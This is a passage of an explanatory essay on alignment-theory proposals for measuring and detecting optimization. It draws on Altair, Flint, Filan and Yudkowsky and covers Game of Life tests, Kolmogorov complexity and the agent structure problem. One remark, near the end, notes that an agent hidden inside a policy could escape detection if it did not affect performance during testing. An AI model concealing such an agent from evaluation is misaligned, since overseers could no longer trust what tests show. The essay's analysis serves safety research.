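A trajectory can also beat the average by luck. For example, if most probes on flat ground stay where they land, a probe that a chance gust blows into a ditch gets a positive counterfactual score. So Altair asks how much of the starting state could change before the high score disappears.

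In *The ground of optimization*, Flint measures a whole system's *robustness* by how many ways it can be disturbed and still reach its target, and by how large those disturbances can be. A self-driving car can cope with being moved to another street, but perhaps not with a change to a critical bit of its computer's memory. One reviewer pointed out that robustness adds nothing to Flint's definition of optimization, since a system that is still inside its basin of attraction will head for the target. That seems right, but it still helps to ask how wide the basin is and in which directions.

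Flint has two other measures. *Duality* is how clearly a system divides into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized. A robot and the vase it is moving divide clearly, while a growing tree doesn't. *Retargetability* is whether a microscopic change can give the system a different target. Changing a few memory cells could make the robot move the vase somewhere else, but no microscopic change will make a ball roll to a different place in its valley. The tree is in between, because changing the shape of its leaves would mean editing the DNA in all its cells.

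Adding a robot to the ball and valley shows how improving one of these measures can worsen another. If a barrier blocks the ball, the robot can lift it over, so the system copes with more kinds of disturbance. But the robot also introduces weak points. Cutting a wire could disable it, and flipping the sign in a calculation could make it carry the ball to the highest point instead of the lowest.

Altair examines robustness by taking one case of high relative optimization, keeping the ordering and time span fixed, and varying the starting state. He doubts that a single number can capture the result. For example, flipping one bit in a computer might eliminate the optimization completely, while moving a particle on the other side of the world will almost never matter, unless the particle becomes a cosmic ray that later flips that bit.

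For continuous quantities, Altair considers taking the derivative of relative optimization along each dimension. One could then rank the dimensions by how sensitive the system is to them, or use the length of the gradient as the measure. He objects that a metre of position and a unit of momentum aren't directly comparable, and that each derivative requires running the system forward and adding up the probability of all the states above the result. His main objection is that we care about robustness because we don't know exactly what state the system is in, so he would rather put a probability distribution over starting states and look at the average and spread of the resulting optimization.

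The crater shows why Altair is right to reject the gradient. A probe one metre inside the rim will reach the bottom after any tiny nudge, so the derivative doesn't reveal that a two-metre push would send it out of the crater. The gradient can also make a system look fragile when it isn't. A probe that starts slightly lower gains fewer bits because it has a shorter way to go, even though it is just as certain to arrive. Tracking the absolute optimization of the final state would avoid this second problem.

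In Altair's proposal, the checks for robustness and counterfactual optimization both average over starting states, but they need different sets of states. A high average indicates robustness, but it lowers the counterfactual score because it is subtracted from the system's own gain. If both checks use the same set *X* and every start in it gains the same number of bits, the system is perfectly robust but has a counterfactual score of zero. For the crater, one could test robustness with other landing points in the same crater and use planets with other landscapes as the baseline.

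### The glider gun

Altair's concrete test uses John Conway's Game of Life, which runs on a grid of square cells, each either live or dead. In each new generation, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. All other cells die or stay dead. A *glider* is a five-cell pattern that travels diagonally, and a *glider gun* is a larger pattern that keeps producing gliders.

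To test how robust a glider gun is, Altair would put it on an otherwise empty board and rank states by how many gliders they contain. He would then flip one cell, run the board for 1,000 generations, count the gliders, and repeat this for every cell on the board. The best-known gun, Bill Gosper's, fires every 30 generations, so undisturbed it would produce about 33 gliders. Altair expects most flips either to make no difference or to leave almost no gliders. A histogram of the losses would show how sharp this split is, and therefore how gracefully the gun fails. He hadn't run the test when he posted the draft, but he noted that he "would actually love to".

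Part of the result is predictable, because a lone live cell more than two cells away from any other live cell dies in the next generation without affecting anything. Gosper's gun starts as 36 live cells in a 36-by-9 rectangle, so at most 40 × 13 = 520 cells are close enough to matter. On a board of a million cells, at least 99.9% of flips would do nothing, and a bigger board would make the gun look even more robust.

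Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar ran into the same problem in *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (2021). They call a pattern robust for a target if it reaches the target in every one of a chosen set of surroundings. For example, an "eater" can absorb certain approaching gliders, leaving only the eater on the board. They originally counted the empty board as an optimizing system too, because stray cells on it die out, but corrected the post after realizing that every finite pattern passes that test.

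So the flips that matter for Altair's test are the ones close to the gun, and the gun is unlikely to recover from them. A commenter on Krakovna and Kumar's post wrote that changing anything in a Life pattern typically makes it explode, leaving scattered debris and a few escaping gliders. Even a block, a stable two-by-two square, recovers from losing a cell but not from gaining a live cell next to it. At the time, it was an open problem whether any pattern could recover from every possible single flip.

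Krakovna and Kumar also suspect that a pattern can't easily be both robust and retargetable. One can build a computer inside Life and give it a new target by changing its input, but anything else on the board that changes the input will also change the target.

### Bottle caps

In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, Daniel Filan argues against the idea that a system optimizes something if that thing scores much higher than it would if the system didn't exist or did something random. Water stays in a bottle much more reliably with a cap on, so by this definition the cap optimizes for keeping it there. Filan, who credits Demski with the example, thinks the cap is just a rigid object that some optimizer designed.

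Flint's definition excludes the bottle cap. The water starts inside the bottle and stays there, so the target set is no smaller than the basin of attraction. A water molecule moved outside the bottle also has no tendency to go back in.

Altair mentions bottle caps straight after his formula for counterfactual optimization, and says that the measures let us discuss them "much more precisely". He doesn't do the calculation. If we rank states by how much water is in the bottle, a full bottle with a cap stays full, so its relative optimization is zero. If *X* consists of this bottle and an identical one without a cap, which loses enough water to drop by 2 bits, the average is −1 and the capped bottle's counterfactual optimization is +1. The cap is counted as optimizing even though nothing has moved up the ordering, which is what Filan was complaining about.

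A commenter on Altair's draft was surprised that the bottle cap example came up there and not under robustness. The commenter thought a cap fails to count as an optimizer because it stops keeping the water in when its environment changes. Someone commenting on Filan's post had made a similar point by imagining a superintelligent bottle cap that has its own manufacturing arms and stays on no matter what humans try.

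Robustness does separate those two caps, but I don't think it can identify an optimizer on its own. A steel flask welded shut will keep water in through much more than a screw cap will, and nobody would call the weld an optimizer. Flint's requirement that the target be smaller than the basin also excludes the weld, because spilled water doesn't return to the flask.

Filan, in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* (2024), later gave the opposite kind of counterexample, in which the definition fails to count someone who is optimizing. Filan is trying hard to win a game of Go. He doesn't know that the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind him, ready to take over if Filan plays badly or vanishes. Removing Filan would make his side more likely to win, so the definition implies that he isn't optimizing to win. A commenter replied that if Filan only wanted his side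 to win, failing to hand over to Shin would be a shortcoming, and that his actual goal may be to win by himself.

Altair's measure gives Filan a negative score if the starting states in *X* scramble him but keep Shin, and a positive score if they scramble both. Filan thinks Flint's definition gives the right answer, though perhaps only against a weaker opponent.

### Locating the optimizer

Altair would use the same kind of test to find where in a system the optimization comes from. He would take a Life board that scores highly, change a group of cells, and run it again. If the score collapses, he thinks it is reasonable to say the optimizer is "in" those cells. He suggests some sort of binary search could narrow down the region.

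Some optimizers have no particular location. Altair calls evolution a non-localized optimizer, meaning that if you destroyed any one square mile of the Earth's surface, the surrounding life would eventually fill it back in.

The test can also give a false positive. Changing some blank cells might create a glider that flies into the optimizer and destroys it. Those cells weren't part of the optimizer, although it needed them to be blank to succeed. Altair hopes that changing one cell at a time will prevent most such cases. With larger changes, he thinks it would take increasing luck to create an object of the right size and direction to destroy the optimizer. But random patterns in Life often produce gliders, so filling a large blank area at random is riskier than he suggests. Erasing cells would be safer, since erasing a blank area does nothing.

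Backups are a bigger problem for a binary search. If a room contains two tidying robots, one in each half, and either can do the whole job, disabling one makes no difference, so the search would find nothing in either half. With Shin as the backup, the search would also miss the Go player, since the side still wins when the player vanishes.

The test can also pick out parts that are necessary but don't seem to be optimizing. Filan's other example is his liver. He couldn't earn money without it, but it would be odd to say that his liver is optimizing his bank balance. Altair's test would still locate the optimizer partly in the liver. Flint thinks that asking which part is the optimizer often has no answer, and compares it to asking whether the fuel pump is a car's true "engine of locomotion". He advises asking only whether the whole system is optimizing. That avoids the liver problem, but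 it also rules out identifying the robot as the optimizer in the room, where the question does seem to have an answer.

### Bits per unit of time

None of these scores include how long the system took. Altair proposes using *optimization power* for the rate:

*P*<sub>Ω</sub>(*x*, *t*) = Ω(*f*<sup>*t*</sup>(*x*) | *x*)/*t*

This usage follows physics, where power is energy per unit of time. But Yudkowsky uses the same term for the total number of bits, and suggests measuring intelligence by dividing that total by the resources used.

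An average rate can hide when the optimization happens. If the sample-return rocket scores 20 bits after a 200-day flight, its average power is a tenth of a bit per day, although it gains all 20 bits on landing. Altair therefore suggests plotting optimization over the whole trajectory, and he describes three shapes the curve might take.

One rises exponentially, which Altair considers extremely common. He suspects there are theorems about which systems behave this way but doesn't offer any. Exponential growth in bits is very fast. If a system goes from 1 bit to 2, 4 and then 8, the prior probability of doing at least as well falls from 1/2 to 1/4, 1/16 and 1/256. If there are finitely many states, each with nonzero probability, the growth has to stop at some point, as in the eight-state system, which can't get past 3 bits.

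Another curve falls for a while and then overtakes the first. Altair compares this to investing and thinks it could indicate an agent that accepts worse states now to reach better ones later. The last curve stays low for a long time and then rises sharply, as it might if an agent spent years learning and gathering resources before using them all at once. He compares this to a "fast takeoff", a sudden jump in an AI system's capabilities.

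The shapes are weak evidence of an agent, though. A probe with enough speed can roll over a ridge into a deeper crater, which makes its curve fall before it rises. The rocket's curve stays flat until the landing simply because of how its ordering ranks the states.

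## Detecting optimization when the target is unknown

All the measurements so far need someone to supply the ordering. When nobody knows what a system is optimizing for, working backwards from where it ends up isn't enough to detect optimization, because any system looks like a strong optimizer if the ordering ranks its final state above all others.

Suppose someone flips a fair coin twenty times, then chooses an ordering that ranks the resulting sequence first. That sequence had a probability of 1 in 1,048,576, so its absolute optimization (the bits of surprise at a result ranked this high) is 20 bits. Any other sequence would also have scored 20 bits if it had been ranked first. In a continuous system, the score could be infinite.

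Altair discusses this paradox in *Draft: Detecting optimization* and thinks it needs an answer before anyone accepts his framework. He can't just ban contrived orderings, because his definition allows any ordering.

### The answer from Bayes' theorem

Probability theory has a nearly identical puzzle. A fair coin is exactly as likely to give twenty heads as any other particular sequence, yet anyone who saw twenty heads would suspect the coin. Altair's explanation is that people implicitly compare hypotheses. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of a hypothesis *H* after seeing evidence *E*:

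P(*H* | *E*) = P(*E* | *H*) P(*H*) / P(*E*)

When we compare two hypotheses, P(*E*) cancels, so the new odds are the old odds multiplied by how many times likelier the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other.

A coin that always lands heads is 1,048,576 times more likely than a fair coin to give twenty heads. Altair, who doesn't think he has ever seen an unfair coin, gives the always-heads coin a prior of 0.0001 and the fair coin 0.999. After twenty heads, the odds are about 105 to 1 in favour of the always-heads coin. Someone who started with odds of 1 to 1,000 would reach about 1,049 to 1.

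Altair leaves the remaining 0.0009 for other hypotheses, such as a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. That coin gives twenty heads about 12% of the time, so if it gets the whole 0.0009, it ends up slightly more probable than the always-heads coin. Twenty heads are therefore strong evidence that something favours heads, but much weaker evidence about what that something is.

If the flips instead give a random-looking sequence, a coin fated to produce exactly that sequence also makes the result 1,048,576 times as likely as a fair coin does. But there is one such coin for every possible sequence. If all the fated coins equally share prior odds of 1 to 1,000, each starts at about 1 to a billion, and seeing the sequence raises the matching coin's odds only to 1 to 1,000. Altair doesn't do this calculation, but he says the prior must be small enough to compensate.

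If the system can be run again, a simpler solution is to check whether it produces the same result. In the coin example, if the next twenty flips gave the same jumble, the odds that the coin was rigged to produce it would rise to 1,049 to 1. The second run can test the ordering because the ordering was chosen after the first result but before the second.

When a system ends in some state *x*, Altair compares the hypothesis that it got there by chance with the hypothesis that some mechanism optimized towards *x*. Chance has the higher prior because optimizers are fairly rare. But if *x* looks special, an optimizer may be so much more likely than chance to have produced it that optimization becomes the more probable hypothesis. An optimizer aimed at exactly *x* is still possible when *x* looks random, but its prior is tiny.

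This comparison requires some idea of what an optimizer would achieve, as well as what chance would. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* showed why. If we know that any optimizer present would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence against an optimizer, even though chance would do that well only once in 1,024 tries. If an optimizer were instead equally likely to achieve anything from 0 to 100 bits, a result between 10 and 11 bits would favour an optimizer over chance by about 20 to 1.

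### From special states to short programs

The argument also needs a definition of "special", because intuition isn't reliable enough. In Altair's example, a series of flips that matches the binary digits of pi looks random until someone recognizes it.

Altair proposes judging states by their Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs them. The hypotheses are then all possible programs, and shorter programs get more weight. In the standard version, each extra bit of length halves the weight. A program that prints a million digits of pi is short, so it gets a reasonable prior. A typical sequence of a million coin flips has no program much shorter than the sequence itself.

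If a sequence of *n* flips has complexity *K*, its shortest program has a weight of about 2<sup>−*K*</sup>, while chance gives the sequence a probability of 2<sup>−*n*</sup>. The evidence against chance is therefore about *n* − *K* bits. *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics* (Ebtekar and Hutter, 2023) uses a general form of this quantity to express how implausible it is that a physical state arose by chance at equilibrium. Chance rarely produces a high value, because fewer than 2<sup>*n*−*k*</sup> programs are shorter than *n* − *k* bits, so fewer than one sequence in 2<sup>*k*</sup> can be shortened by more than *k* bits.

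The exact complexity depends on the programming language. This makes the measure useless for twenty flips, because in many languages even a program that prints twenty heads takes more than 20 bits. The choice of language hardly matters for large physical systems. Ebtekar and Hutter consider two languages so different that translating between them takes a 12-gibibyte program, and calculate that any system's entropy would still differ by less than a trillionth of a joule per kelvin between the two.

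Altair left himself a note to explain how Kolmogorov complexity covers every computable ordering, but didn't write the explanation. Much of it follows from a fact that Ebtekar and Hutter use: one can describe a state by describing a set that contains it and then giving its position in the set. Suppose there are 2<sup>*n*</sup> equally likely states, and the system's state scores *b* bits under an ordering that takes *r* bits to describe. Only 2<sup>*n*−*b*</sup> states rank at least that high, so the position takes *n* − *b* bits. The whole description takes about

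*r* + (*n* − *b*)

bits, plus a few to say how large the set is. The state is therefore compressible by roughly *b* − *r* bits.

For example, 700 heads in 1,000 flips scores about 123 bits if more heads is better. If that ordering takes 30 bits to describe, the sequence can be compressed by about 80 or 90 bits, even if the heads are scattered with no visible pattern. But the description of an ordering invented to put one random-looking sequence first has to include the sequence itself, so *r* is about as large as *b* and there is no saving.

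Altair expects *r* to be small for real optimizers. If an optimizer represents its ordering inside itself, the representation has to be much smaller than the whole state, because the optimizer is only part of that state.

### Yudkowsky's version

Yudkowsky proposed a similar test in 2008. A message describing what a mind wants and how powerful it is would be worth sending only if it shortens the description of what happens by more than its own length.

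With a prior of 1 in 1,000, specifying that a coin always lands heads takes about 10 bits. For the jumbled sequence, specifying that the coin is fated takes about 10 bits, and specifying which sequence it is fated to give takes another 20.

| Result | Listing the flips (bits) | Naming a target (bits) | Saving (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty heads | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Random-looking jumble | 20 | 30 | −10 |

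The number of bits saved is the logarithm of the Bayesian odds, so saving 10 bits corresponds to odds of about 1,000 to 1. Yudkowsky adds that some of the evidence is used to work out what the target is, and only the rest counts as evidence of optimization. Here the first ten heads are used to identify the target, which leaves the next ten as evidence of optimization.

He also requires that there be no better description that leaves out optimization, which rules out the always-heads coin. Yudkowsky accepts that whether something counts as optimization depends on the observer. A powerful enough mind might model a human brain like the moving parts of a machine, without needing to assume that people want anything.

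Altair wants a test that doesn't depend on the observer. In the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, one reader complained that if entropy reflects our uncertainty, we seem forced to say that ice cubes melt because we become less sure of their state. Altair replied that frozen water has a lower Kolmogorov complexity than liquid water, and that this is "a fact about the territory and not our maps". He thought a system was being objectively optimized if the complexity of its state was falling, though he hadn't finished the mathematics.

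### Limits of the complexity test

Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. The length of any program that prints a state is an upper limit on the state's complexity, but no method can prove that a particular state's complexity is very high. If one could, a short program could use it to search for a state with provably enormous complexity and print it. That program would be a short description of the state, which is a contradiction. So a detector can confirm a pattern when it finds one, but can't rule one out. For instance, an ordinary file compressor would find no pattern in the digits of pi, even though a short program can print them.

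Simple states also arise without anything most people would call an optimizer, as when water freezes into a regular crystal. Altair can accept this, since his definition already includes balls rolling downhill, but it means low complexity doesn't show that anything like an agent is present. Dingle and Hutter (2026), in *Simplicity and Complexity in Combinatorial Optimization*, argue that the extreme solutions to optimization problems are, under certain circumstances, more likely to be simple. That supports the idea that optimizers tend to produce simple states, but detecting optimization requires the reverse inference, from a simple state to an optimizer.

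The test can also miss optimization. Someone who saves a good novel on a blank disk moves the disk up any ordering that favours good novels. But a blank disk is about as simple as a disk can be, so saving the novel makes it more complex.

Altair began a fourth draft, *Draft: Inferring minimizers* (2023), to explain how to apply Kolmogorov complexity to trajectories. He planned to start with an easy case and distinguished orderings by their "shape". For example, the integers in their usual order have no least element, but 0 is the least if you order them by absolute value. The draft stops just after he observes that an ordering either has a least element or doesn't.

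The easy case was presumably a process that heads for the least element. If a process drives an integer towards 0, complexity would fall, because the process ends at a number with a very short description. A process that pushes the integer upwards forever also moves steadily along an ordering, but complexity would rise, because larger numbers tend to take longer to describe.

### Why the drop must be local

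A further problem comes from physics. The laws of classical mechanics are reversible, meaning that each state could have come from only one earlier state. Let *x* be the state of a closed system and *y* its state after time *t* under a reversible rule *f*. Given *y*, *f* and *t*, a program can run the rule backwards and recover *x*. The shortest description of *x* therefore can't be much longer than the descriptions of those three things together:

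K(*x*) ≤ K(*y*) + K(*f*) + K(*t*) + *c*

Here *c* is a constant for the program that does the reversing. It follows that

K(*x*) − K(*y*) ≤ K(*f*) + K(*t*) + *c*

So the complexity of the whole system can fall by little more than the number of bits needed to describe the rule and the elapsed time. Ebtekar and Hutter calculate that describing the elapsed time takes at most about 219 bits, for any whole number of Planck times up to the age of the universe. By comparison, freezing a gram of water removes about 10<sup>23</sup> bits of entropy, which for nearly all states is about the same as complexity. The heat leaving the water carries those bits into the surroundings.

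Running the rule forwards puts a similar limit on how much complexity can rise. Ebtekar and Hutter prove a precise version of both limits and conclude that substantial changes in the entropy of a closed system require randomness. In classical physics, this randomness comes from describing states only to a limited precision. In *Causality – Complexity – Consistency*, Baumeler and Wolf (2016) argue for a similar law in computing, under which a logically reversible computation can't decrease the complexity of the tape's contents. Unlike the ordinary second law of thermodynamics, their law has no exceptions due to chance.

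In a reversible world, the complexity of the whole system barely changes, so someone has to choose which part to examine. This is awkward for Altair, who treats optimization as something a whole system does. His toy examples avoid the problem because they aren't reversible. In the Game of Life, many different boards can turn into the same empty board, so the complexity of a whole board can drop sharply.

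Yudkowsky had an answer for cases where the preferences are known. Forcing a switch into the position that saves the world requires dumping a bit of entropy somewhere else, perhaps as a photon of waste heat. You care about the switch and not the photon, so the new state ranks higher in your ordering. When the target is unknown, you have no ordering to use in deciding whether to look at the switch or the photon.

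Daniel C's *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization*, which came out of work with Ebtekar, describes where the entropy can go when an agent lowers the entropy of part of the world. The agent can release it as waste heat, or store it in memory as Maxwell's demon does. In that thought experiment, the demon watches gas molecules and opens a small door to let them all collect on one side of a room. Because the underlying physics is reversible, the demon's memory must record where the molecules started.

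The remaining option uses information the agent already has. If its memory contains a copy of the room's state, it can use that copy to reset the room without adding entropy anywhere, because a description of the whole system only had to include that information once. The agent can't erase the last copy without adding entropy elsewhere.

Daniel C also supports Altair's hope for an objective measure. The demon's remaining capacity to tidy the gas depends on how much free memory it has, and that capacity shouldn't change just because an outside observer changes their mind about what the memory contains. With Kolmogorov complexity, the capacity depends on how compressible the memory's contents are. This argument makes a good case for an objective measure of entropy, but Daniel C still takes the split between agent, tidied part and surroundings as given.

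### Other signs of an optimizer

Altair suggests two more intuitive checks, which work when a localized part of the system controls the optimization. One is to see whether the process still succeeds in other environments. The other is to look inside it for an explicit criterion, sensors, and actuators that respond to what the sensors detect.

He also thinks the paradox causes little trouble in practice, because people usually have a goal in mind when they measure optimization. They worry about machines that threaten something they care about, rather than machines that optimize for a random ordering, and they can use what they care about as the ordering. This is reasonable when the danger is known, but it doesn't help much in finding out what an unfamiliar system is optimizing for.

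The *agent structure problem*, the question of whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like structure, connects Altair's two checks. Scott Garrabrant wrote a short post about the question in 2019, and the alignment researcher John Wentworth later offered a bounty for progress on it. Altair led a team working on the problem at AI Safety Camp in early 2024 and described the results in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024).

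Agent-like behaviour means reliably steering towards some outcome in a wide range of environments. Agent-like structure means a model of the world that updates with observations, a planning module that proposes actions and predicts their results, and a representation of values used to choose between those results. A system could conceivably have the behaviour without the structure.

The proposed formalism splits the world into an environment and a *policy*, which may or may not be an agent. At each step the policy receives an observation, updates its internal state and outputs an action. The environment changes in response and produces the next observation. One runs every policy in every environment of some varied class, scores the results, and discards the policies that perform badly.

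One objection is that a look-up table listing the right action for every possible series of observations could perform as well as any agent without having any interesting structure. But with just two possible observations per step, the table would need over a billion rows to cover every series of thirty. So Altair's team also discards policies with descriptions longer than some limit. The limit can't be too low, or it would exclude agents as well.

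The hoped-for theorem would give a minimum amount of agent structure for any policy that survives. If *L* is the limit on length, *t* the running time and ε the allowed shortfall from ideal performance, it would have the form

structure(policy) ≥ *g*(*L*, *t*, ε)

where 0 means no agent structure and 1 means an ideal agent. Ideally, *g* would approach 1 as the running time grows, the shortfall shrinks and the length limit tightens towards the length of an actual agent. The inequality would be true but useless if *g* were always 0.

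Altair writes that the team doesn't have a theorem of this kind or "even a conjecture", because nobody has yet defined the measure of structure, the environments or the policies precisely enough. A commenter suggested a DeepMind paper, *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, which contains a theorem on a related question. Altair said he hadn't been able to understand its formalism and thought some of its assumptions were fairly limiting.

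Even the hoped-for theorem wouldn't identify an unknown target, because someone has to choose the performance measure before scoring the policies. Altair notes that a policy can score well on one measure while pursuing a slightly different one. In reply to a comment, he acknowledged that the theorem could also miss an agent hidden inside a policy if that agent didn't affect performance during the test.

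Dovetail's wiki page *Agent structure problem* calls the idea a "pre-formal conjecture" and argues that a negative answer would also be useful. It would mean that some systems perform reliably in many environments without being agents, and the group thinks such systems would be less dangerous. Their lack of agent structure doesn't establish this by itself, since a look-up table that reliably produces a harmful result does as much damage as an agent that produces it, at least in the situations the table covers.

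Later work at Dovetail has moved towards related questions, such as which agents must contain models of the world and which can be described by a finite automaton. Dovetail's *Defining agents* still lists a formal criterion for finding agents and optimization as something to be discovered. *Our research agenda*, also from Dovetail, says that problems like this don't yet have well-defined success criteria, and that part of the work is to find definitions people can agree on.
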